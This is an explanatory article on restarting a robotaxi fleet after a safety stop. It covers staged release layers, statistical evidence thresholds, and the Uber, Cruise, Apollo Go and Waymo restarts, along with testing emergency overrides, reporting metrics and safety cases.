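A car held to 25 mph on a 45 mph road creates a new danger, because other drivers come up behind it going 20 mph faster. Some will brake late and others will overtake where they shouldn't. The sample plan therefore limits which roads the cars may use as well as their speed. On a single-lane road where traffic normally moves at 40 mph, one car at 25 mph delays everyone behind it by 54 seconds per mile.

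Passengers also lose time. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about long trips across the city before Waymo's cars could use freeways. Some passengers will drive themselves instead, on the same roads at normal speed.

Less obviously, low-speed driving provides little evidence of how the cars will handle freeways. A car on a 25 mph street rarely has to detect anything more than 50 metres away, merge with fast traffic or read a lane closure at 65 mph, so a defect in any of those abilities can pass the first three gates unnoticed. If the 100 cars in the sample plan's freeway layer drive a third of their miles on freeways, they cover only 84,000 freeway miles in two weeks, compared with more than three million miles on streets by then.

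### How railways restart after an earthquake

Railways have long used a version of this procedure. When an earthquake early-warning system detects the first waves, trains brake automatically before the strongest shaking arrives. BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid-transit system, slows its trains to 26 mph. AREMA, the American association of railway engineers, recommends a response based on the earthquake's magnitude and distance. After a small or distant earthquake, trains may continue normally. After a stronger one, they run at restricted speed until staff have inspected the track. Near the centre of a major one, they remain stopped until the inspection is done.

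US federal rules define restricted speed as one that lets a train stop within half the distance the driver can see, and never more than 20 mph. Two trains approaching each other on one track can then both stop before they meet. The same half-distance rule would suit a robotaxi on a narrow street. With a radar range of 65 metres, the car would have to stop within 32.5 metres, which it can do from about 32 mph. The sample plan's 25 mph limit leaves some margin for a wet road.

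A slow period can last for weeks. An earthquake off Fukushima on 16 March 2022 derailed a bullet train and damaged Japan's Tohoku line. The whole line reopened on 14 April, with trains running slowly over the damaged section, and the normal timetable returned on 13 May.

After an earthquake, railway engineers can walk along the track and look for damage, and once the track is sound, it is sound for every train. A robotaxi operator can't check software as directly. A defect may appear only with a particular arrangement of cones at a particular angle of light, so 1,000 safe trips past one set of cones don't show that the vehicles will pass the next set safely. Railways inspect again after a strong aftershock, however far the earlier inspection had got, and a fleet operator should also repeat its checks after another incident of the kind that stopped the fleet.

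### Three million miles without an incident

Suppose the operator wants to show that the defect now causes fewer than one incident per million miles. The rule of three from the restart record works for miles as well as tests. If incidents are independent and the true rate is λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn), and the upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

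A fleet has to drive about 3 million miles without an incident to show that its rate is below one incident per million miles. If one incident occurs, the required total rises to 4.74 million miles.

| Vehicles | Miles a day | Days needed with no incident | Days needed with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9,000 | 333 | 527 |
| 150 | 27,000 | 111 | 176 |
| 400 | 72,000 | 42 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 180,000 | 17 | 26 |

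The operator can gather evidence quickly only by releasing the cars before there is enough evidence to clear them. The sample plan has this problem too, since it reaches 3.15 million miles just before the freeway layer and 80% of those miles come from the full fleet.

Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The invented fleet would take just over four years to drive that far, and 50 of its cars would take 84 years.

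The gate should count a serious incident only if the old defect may have contributed to it. The invented fleet normally has one serious incident of any kind per million miles. If any single one sent the fleet back, even a perfectly repaired fleet would have only about a 4% chance of reaching the freeway layer. After a serious incident, engineers should read the car's logs before the next day's release and send the fleet back unless they can rule out that the old defect contributed.

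#### What can stand in for missing miles

A precursor is a more frequent event that comes before the incidents the operator wants to prevent. Suppose the driving system fails to brake in time for an object 100 times for every serious incident it causes. Then 30,000 miles with no such failure support the same claim as 3 million miles with no serious incident, and 50 cars can drive that shorter distance in under four days.

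The method fails if the ratio changes. For example, a fix that makes the driving system hand over to the override less often may reduce recorded disagreements without preventing any collisions. The operator should therefore count precursors using records from equipment that the fix did not change, such as the override's own log.

Counting encounters instead of miles also helps. The sample gate requires 6,000 lane changes near a stationary object, which 50 cars can complete in three days if each makes 40 a day. If there are no failures, the failure rate is below 0.05% per lane change with 95% confidence, compared with a bound of 0.5% from the 600 lane changes in the restart record.

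In a replay, engineers feed the recorded sensor data from an incident to the repaired software. If the repaired software brakes earlier than the original did, the other vehicles in the recording still move as they did in the incident, so engineers then need a simulation in which the surrounding traffic responds.

A simulation can also vary the speed, the light and the position of the parked van thousands of times overnight. However, 100,000 simulated successes give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate in the simulator only. If the simulated lidar returns are cleaner than those on a wet street, the real failure rate could be far higher. Simulating the original incident with the old software is a useful check. If the old software passes, the simulator is leaving out whatever caused the failure.

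For fast roads, the operator can run the repaired software in a car that a person drives. The software receives live sensor data and decides what it would do, but doesn't control the car. Testing fifty such cars on freeways at night could show whether the software recognises closed lanes, without any car entering one. The test wouldn't show how the software handles the results of its own decisions.

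### Building confidence from safe driving

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini analyse this kind of gradual release in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2021). They ask how much confidence a company may draw from an early period without accidents, and whether that confidence can justify a longer period of operation. They aim to show only that an accident in the next period is unlikely enough, not that a vehicle meets a lifetime accident target before it enters service.

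Their method needs some confidence to start with, from testing and analysis. It then assumes the worst about everything the assessor doesn't know. A simplified version goes as follows. Let θ be the probability, before the release, that the fix removed the defect completely. If it didn't, the defect causes accidents at some unknown rate λ. After t miles without an accident, the chance of also getting through the next n miles is

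[θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λ(t+n))] / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λt)]

The assessor doesn't know λ, so the method uses the value that gives the smallest result. The most dangerous rate is an intermediate one, because a very frequent defect would already have appeared and a very rare one probably won't appear soon.

With θ at 90%, the worst-case risk of an accident depends only on how the next stretch compares with the past.

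| Length of the next stretch | Highest risk of an accident from the defect |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of the miles already driven | 0.4% |
| Equal to the miles already driven | 2.6% |
| Three times the miles already driven | 4.9% |
| Ten times the miles already driven | 7.3% |

With no safe miles, the bound would be 10%. This supports the intuition that each release layer can be larger than the last but shouldn't be enormously larger. In the sample plan, the cars have driven 630,000 miles before all 1,000 return to the streets, and the full fleet then drives four times as far in two weeks. The bound for those two weeks is 5.5%. If the operator reviews the logs after three and a half days, when the full fleet has doubled the total mileage, the bound up to that review is 2.6%.

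The argument holds only if the next miles are like the last ones. A car that goes from 35 to 45 mph faces different dangers, so its earlier miles are weaker evidence of safety at the new speed. The sample plan changes speed and the number of cars together in two places, which saves time but weakens the case for each change. An operator could largely fix this by letting 50 cars use the new speed for two days before the others follow.

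The other weak point is θ, the engineers' confidence in the fix. Engineers who have just worked hard on a fix may trust it more than they should, and the formula can't correct for this. If θ should really be 50%, the highest risk over a future stretch as long as the past one is 17% instead of 2.6%.

### Uber, Cruise and Apollo Go

Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash in Tempe. Its cars drove a loop of about a mile between two of its offices, at no more than 25 mph, on weekdays in daylight, with two employees in each car. These limits made its first layer stricter than the one in the sample plan.

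The limits kept the risk low, but they also excluded almost all the conditions of the Tempe crash, which happened at night on a wide road at over 40 mph. Clean laps of the loop could show that the repaired brakes caused few false alarms on slow streets, but Uber had to rely on test tracks and simulation to test whether the car would now handle a pedestrian crossing a fast road in the dark. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

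Cruise restarted from an even earlier stage after its October 2023 crash. In April 2024 it sent out human-driven cars in Phoenix to collect road data. In May the cars began driving themselves there with a safety driver at the wheel, and Dallas and Houston followed in June. In September the company announced a return to the Bay Area with up to five cars, in Sunnyvale and Mountain View. It had still not resumed driverless rides when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

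General Motors ended Cruise's return to service, citing the time and money that a robotaxi business would take and the growing competition. As far as the public record shows, safety was not the reason. While an operator gathers the evidence required for each stage, it has to pay for cars that earn nothing. It should estimate that cost before a stop, because a company that runs short of money a few months in will be tempted to require less evidence.

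Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August 2026, more than four months after its outage there, and started in the outer districts. Stopped cars would probably block fewer people there than on the city's elevated ring roads. But Baidu has not publicly explained the outage, so outsiders can't tell whether service in those districts could show that the problem was fixed. If the servers failed under the load of several hundred cars, a small group of cars in the suburbs would run without trouble even if nobody had fixed the servers.

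The same kind of problem appeared during San Francisco's blackout, when remote staff could answer requests from a few cars but not from hundreds. An operator that releases cars in small layers will always miss faults that appear only when many cars are running. It can look for these faults by adding simulated cars to the real ones, so that the servers and staff receive as many requests as 1,000 cars would send while only 50 are on the road.

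### Waymo's return to freeways

When Waymo first introduced freeway rides, it gave driverless ones to employees and their guests for more than a year before selling any, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. In November 2025 it opened some freeway trips to the public in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

In the spring, Waymo returned its cars to freeways after a restriction for the first time. It had restricted freeway driving after the April incidents in Phoenix until it improved the cars' awareness of closures. But on 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in a different way, by driving between the cones, according to NHTSA. A release test limited to whether cars now obeyed ramp closures would have missed this.

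Waymo then stopped all freeway driving and wrote new software. According to the same recall notice, cars began receiving the update on 16 June, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and all the driverless cars had the update by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported that public rides followed on 29 July in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to come. A spokesperson told KJZZ (2026) that Waymo was welcoming riders back after software updates to improve performance around highway construction.

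Waymo resumed freeway service in layers, one city at a time, with nearly five weeks between the first freeway driving and the first public rides. But it divided the layers by city, even though the danger was in construction zones. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Waymo said it was resuming freeway driving across its whole service area, "including areas with construction". A layer that kept driverless cars off any freeway with planned roadworks would have ruled out some trips, but cars with safety drivers could have collected the evidence about closures in the meantime.

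One part of the fix made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. This helps when detection is uncertain, but a car that doesn't detect the zone at all won't slow down. A speed limit in a release layer avoids that weakness because it applies whether or not the car detects the zone.

#### Two quiet months

The closed-lane incidents in the November recall began two months after public rides resumed, and then occurred about once every four and a half days. At that rate, the first two months of rides would have produced about 14 incidents, and the chance of seeing none would have been around one in a million.

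Something must therefore have changed, unless the recall leaves out earlier incidents. The number of freeway miles probably grew, as service returned to more cities and Waymo added freeway rides in Austin in September. The change could also have been a later software release or more roadworks. Waymo would still have passed a gate that required a month without incidents, so an operator needs to keep counting incidents after releasing the last layer and to treat each new city as a separate layer.

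Waymo restricted its cars in two steps after three of them entered the closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, citing the recall filing, reports that the company tightened the cars' operating limits on 6 November to make entries into closed lanes less likely. Three more cars drove into a coned-off work zone on 9 November. Waymo added restrictions on 10 and 11 November, and by the end of 11 November all 4,488 vehicles had an interim remedy.

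The 6 November limits were too weak, which is a common risk when a company adjusts how its cars operate in a layer instead of withdrawing them from it. Surface streets were the last layer without this problem, and under a written rule for going back, the company would have returned the cars there at once.

California's order of 11 November covers Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV noted that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the incidents in May. The department says it will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction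 zone incidents*. This stage gate has no numerical threshold. A numerical version might require the cars to pass 2,000 freeway closures with a safety driver aboard and without trying to enter any of them, which would put the failure rate below 0.15% per closure.

#### Waymo's reply

Waymo stressed that the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, and said that it had restricted freeway driving in its other markets to evaluate its performance. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also called them "largely isolated incidents". Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo described its two November recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology as it moves into more complex driving.

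The lack of collisions in 11 entries into work zones is good news but weak evidence of safety. The chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as 24%, with 95% confidence. Potter also mentions Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure may be right, but it covers all of the company's driverless miles. A few entries into work zones would hardly change it, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are for road workers there.

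Entries into a closure are harder to accept as isolated when the cars share software. Three cars entered the same closure on one day, and the entries continued after two rounds of corrections. Someone assessing a third fix might reasonably start with even odds that it works. If the cars then drove for a period without another entry, the worst-case risk of an entry in the next period of equal length would be 17% under the simplified formula.

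Waymo can still gather better evidence during the ban by testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which it told CBS News it would continue to do. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) suggests that this testing may take place outside California. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that the company was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways until the fix was ready.

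## Testing the stop and judging the design

An operator also needs evidence that the stop itself works, and ordinary driving provides little of it. At 2.3 false stops a day across the hypothetical fleet, each car's override applies the brakes about once every 14 months. The order that halts all 1,000 cars may go unused for years, and a fault in it could stay hidden just as long.

### Testing a system that rarely acts

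#### On the bench and the track

Fault injection tests a system by causing faults on purpose. Engineers connect the override's computer and brake valve to simulated sensors, then cut the power, freeze a lidar feed or flood the network with messages. Fu and colleagues list faults that would make a good starting set, including corrupted memory, a crashed operating system, irregular sensor messages, and objects that the sensors miss or falsely detect. They also describe bench tests in which an earlier version of their architecture detected single faults in a driving simulator and stopped the vehicle.

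Combinations of faults take much longer to test. With 20 kinds of fault there are 380 ordered pairs, which take about 32 hours to test at five minutes each. Ordered sets of three take about 24 days. Fu and colleagues, who found a deadlock in their own design, argue that road tests and simulation can't cover every such case. A computer check of the logic can cover them, but only for a model of the system, and bench tests show whether the real hardware behaves like the model.

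To test whether a car stops on a wet road, engineers need a closed track, a soft dummy and a driving system set to ignore the dummy. The override should stop a car from 25 mph in about 21 metres. If 30 runs give distances between 20 and 24 metres, the override should allow at least 24, because about half of the runs would need more than the average distance. They should repeat the runs with a full load, on a slope, and with the main computer switched off.

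California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to test under controlled conditions that match each operational design domain as closely as practicable before they test on public roads. But few unexpected events happen on a track, so track tests provide little evidence of how often the override will brake unnecessarily in city traffic.

#### Logging the override's decisions without applying them

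The operator can measure false stops by running the override on public roads with its output disconnected from the brakes. The override records each time it would have braked, and staff check the video to see whether there was any danger. About 100 false stops are enough to estimate the rate to within 20%. The whole fleet would produce that many in 43 days.

The same 43 days would provide much less evidence about missed dangers. If the driving system makes one dangerous error per million miles, the fleet would encounter about eight in that time. Even if the override caught all eight, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would still be 31%. Confirming the 0.06% miss rate calculated earlier for two channels would take about 5,000 dangerous situations without a miss, so that evidence has to come mainly from bench tests, track tests and replays.

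Logging also doesn't test the brakes, and it can't show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. If a car's only override is disconnected, the car needs a safety driver or an older version of the override that controls the brakes while the new one only records.

#### Stopping a few cars at the depot

At the depot, staff can send a real, signed stop order to a few cars moving at walking pace. This tests the keys, the receiver, the brakes and the log together. For some of the cars, staff should withhold the drive permission instead, to check that the override applies the brakes when the permission lapses. They should also switch off the depot's Wi-Fi, since the cars won't have it on the street.

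Testing 34 cars a night covers the whole fleet in a month. At five minutes a car, each night's tests take one technician just under three hours. Spreading the tests out also helps reveal shared faults. If a bad update has disabled 10% of the overrides, there is a 97% chance that one night's sample will include at least one affected car.

A depot test can't show what happens when 1,000 cars stop in traffic and all need attention at once.

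#### A full drill

The operator needs a live drill with the police and fire services. Suppose the shift leader orders 200 empty cars to stop at 4 a.m. on a Sunday. Dispatchers and fire crews know about the drill, but the remote staff don't. A dispatcher calls to report a car blocking a fire station, and the operator times how long the dispatcher waits. A fire crew tries to move another car by hand. Afterwards, the two signatories have to complete a restart record, and one of them deliberately doesn't answer the phone.

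If all 20 remote staff take part, they can check 200 cars in 20 minutes, which makes the centre look far better prepared than it is. If only five work and the other 15 stand by, the checks take 80 minutes, close to the 100 minutes needed for the full fleet.

By the earlier estimates, stopping 200 cars for a drill causes between 0.004 and 0.09 serious injuries on average, though empty streets should reduce that. The operator should begin with ten cars, and staff must be able to end the drill at once if a real emergency occurs.

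Quiet streets are also the drill's main weakness, because they don't test the stop amid the jams and crowded curbs of a weekday evening. Drills can't prove reliability either. After ten successful drills over five years, the chance of failure could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Drills are better at exposing practical mistakes, such as an old phone number or a key nobody can find.

In California, a company has to describe how it tests its incident response plans. The state's DMV gives simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises as examples. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented emergency. This costs little and quickly shows whether two managers each think the other is in charge, but it doesn't test whether the cars actually stop.

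### How often to test

An override can fail without anyone noticing until a test or an emergency. Suppose this happens at a rate λ of 1 in 100,000 hours, counting parked hours as well as driving. The chance that the override has failed grows from zero just after a successful test to about λT just before the next one, where T is the time between tests. On average,

chance that the override is dead when needed ≈ λT/2

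With monthly tests, T is 730 hours and the result is about 0.4%. With yearly tests it is about 4%.

A daily self-test shortens the interval between tests for the faults it can detect. If it detects 90% of faults, only the other 10% can go undetected until a full test in which the car brakes.

| Tests | Average chance that a car's override is dead | Dead overrides among 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Full test every year | 4% | A little over 40 |
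| Full test every month | 0.4% | About 4 |
| Daily self-test and a yearly full test | 0.4% | 4 or 5 |
| Daily self-test and a monthly full test | 0.05% | Usually none or 1 |

With monthly tests alone, the override is about six times as likely to be not working as it is to miss a danger on both channels, so testing it more often would improve safety more than better sensors would.

The equipment that sends the stop order needs tests too. The 0.4% chance of failure is worse there, because the order would reach no car at all. The drive permissions would still lapse, but up to ten minutes later. Sending an order to one parked car every day reduces the chance of this failure to about 1 in 8,000.

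Testing can also leave a car with its override disconnected. If a technician forgets to reconnect it after one test in 1,000, then 0.1% of the fleet is unprotected at any time, however often the cars are tested. The existing rule guards against this by letting a car start driving only if its override signals that it is working, as long as the signal also covers the connection to the brakes.

The formula assumes that failures occur at a steady rate and independently in each car. An update can break that assumption by disabling every override overnight, so the operator should install each update on several cars and run a full test on them before the rest receive it.

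### What a reviewer should measure

Six figures give a fair picture of a stop system, provided that the operator counts them honestly.

| Measure | How to count it | How an operator could flatter it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cars stopped within a set time | Divide by every car the order covered | Leave out cars that were out of contact |
| False stops | Per 10,000 vehicle-hours, for each software version | Label unexplained stops "precautionary" |
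| Cars left in live lanes | Share of stopped cars still in a lane after one minute | Leave out cars that block only part of a lane |
| Time to clear them | The median, the slowest 5% and the longest | Give only the average |
| Restarts reversed | Share of restart authorisations after which cars had to stop again or go back a layer | Record the same fault under a new name |
| Hours with the override disabled | Share of all driving hours, including log-only running | Leave out test cars |

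Averages are especially misleading for clearance times. If 950 cars clear the road in two minutes and 50 take an hour, the average is under five minutes. Rudin and colleagues recommend publishing the spread of response times instead of counting only the stops that exceed a fixed limit, such as two minutes. They also recommend adjusting each measure for miles driven or fleet size, and checking it after every software update to the cars or the operations centre.

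They advise against using the number of remote assistance requests to judge a fleet. One company may require approval before a car crosses a double yellow line to pass a parked truck, while another lets an identical car decide for itself. The first company's cars make more requests but may well be safer. A low number of override stops is also ambiguous, because the driving system may be good or someone may have made the override less sensitive.

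Rudin and colleagues propose ten measures, but none counts the hours with the override disabled, which may be the most revealing figure. If the override is off for 1% of driving hours, that alone leaves cars unprotected more than twice as often as faults do when the override is tested monthly.

### California's immobilisation reports

Outsiders rarely see a company's own figures. Until 2026, California's DMV learned of stranded robotaxis only through social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly. Companies must now report each vehicle immobilisation. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets a deadline of 30 September 2026 for the first quarterly reports on deployed fleets. Companies that test driverless cars report monthly.

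The California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* (2025) has columns for the date, time, vehicle number, position, speed limit and how long the stop lasted. The company also enters how it tried to move the car, how it finally did so, and whether the car blocked emergency services or stood on rail tracks. Anyone who can't find the completed reports online can ask for them under the state's public records law, though companies may object to releasing some details.

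Companies file their mileage separately, so a reviewer has to combine it with the immobilisation reports to calculate a rate. If the invented fleet reported 36 immobilisations in a quarter, over about 16.4 million miles, the rate would be 2.2 per million miles. The start times are even more useful, because if 12 of the 36 began within the same ten minutes, the cars probably had a common problem.

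The template has a code for stops that involve several cars, but it applies only when cars from the same manufacturer block lanes within 50 metres of each other. If 100 cars stopped 200 metres apart along a ring road, none would get the code, and a reviewer would have to find the cluster from the dates and positions.

The reports also omit much of what a reviewer would need to judge a fleet-wide stop:

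- **The cause.** There is no column for the trigger, the software version or the reason for the stop. A company can explain these in the narrative column, but the instructions call for a description only when the listed codes don't fit.
- **Cars that recovered.** The definition covers cars that someone had to retrieve or drive. Of the 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout, at most about 64 would have qualified.
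- **Cars at the curb.** A stop counts only in an active travel lane. A fleet-wide stop in which every car pulled over safely would not appear at all.
- **The restart.** Nothing in the template shows who let the car drive again, or when it returned to service.
- **False stops.** Companies must report hard braking only for cars under a testing permit, as the California State Assembly points out. If an override in a deployed car brakes for a shadow and the car then drives on, the public may never hear of it.

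A low count is therefore weak evidence that the stop system is good, but a high count, or a cluster on one evening, is a good reason to ask the company for its logs.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The California DMV requires a description of one with each application for a deployment permit, and may consult outside experts about it. The description must cover 14 topics, including cybersecurity, incident response and the delay on the link to remote staff. None of them is specifically about stopping a whole fleet, so a reviewer should ask separately for the argument that the operator can do so.

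Bloomfield and colleagues build their published templates from claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. "The system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so anyone using the templates divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one. They should label any claim they don't justify as an assumption.

For the invented fleet, the main claim might be that 98% of the cars stop within 60 seconds of an order, and the rest stop by the time their drive permissions lapse, whatever their driving systems do. The table lists some of the supporting claims, each with a defeater (a reason to doubt it).

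| Claim | Evidence | Defeater to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The order reaches every car in contact | Depot tests and drill logs | The depot's Wi-Fi carried the order |
| The override can stop the car whatever the driving system commands | A computer check of its logic, bench faults and track runs | An update to the driving system can change the override's settings |
| A car out of contact stops when its permission lapses | Tests with the radio disconnected | The car's clock was wrong |
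| No car restarts without authorisation | Failed attempts to restart cars without the right key | Nobody tried after a power failure |

The case also needs a "side claim", which explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the main one. They might be enough here, but the main claim is too narrow to show that the fleet is safe, because it covers only what happens after someone gives the order to stop. A fleet that stops in 60 seconds is still dangerous if managers argue for an hour first, so the wider safety case needs another claim about what should trigger a stop and who may order one.

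Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish evidence that a claim is false from evidence that its support is weak. If a log records a car driving on after a stop order, the claim that the order stops every car is false. A faulty clock in the test equipment only weakens the support for that claim, and the team has to repeat the test. They also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe, to expose gaps its designers have overlooked.

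Two other documents can help a reviewer find missing topics. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists what the safety case for an autonomous product should address and calls for independent assessment. It does not prescribe a design or set a pass mark for performance on the road. ISO/TS 5083, an international technical specification from 2025, covers the design and testing of Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving systems. A company can follow both and still have a fleet stop that fails, so the reviewer also needs to see the test results.

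A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one of them caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An operator whose fleet has never needed an emergency stop could easily make the same assumption.

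### Questions that expose a weak design

- Can an update to the driving system change the override's code, settings or list of conditions?
- Which single failure of power, sensors or software would disable both the driving system and the override?
- How far can a car drive after it loses contact with the operations centre?
- When did each car last brake on its override's command, as opposed to passing a self-test?
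- Who can switch the override off, and for how many hours was it off last quarter?
- Can the person on duty at 4 a.m. stop the whole fleet without calling anyone?
- In the last drill, how many cars stopped in live lanes, and how long did the slowest take to clear?
- Can a car start moving just because its link returns or someone cancels the stop order?
- What evidence would persuade the company to keep its fleet parked for another day?
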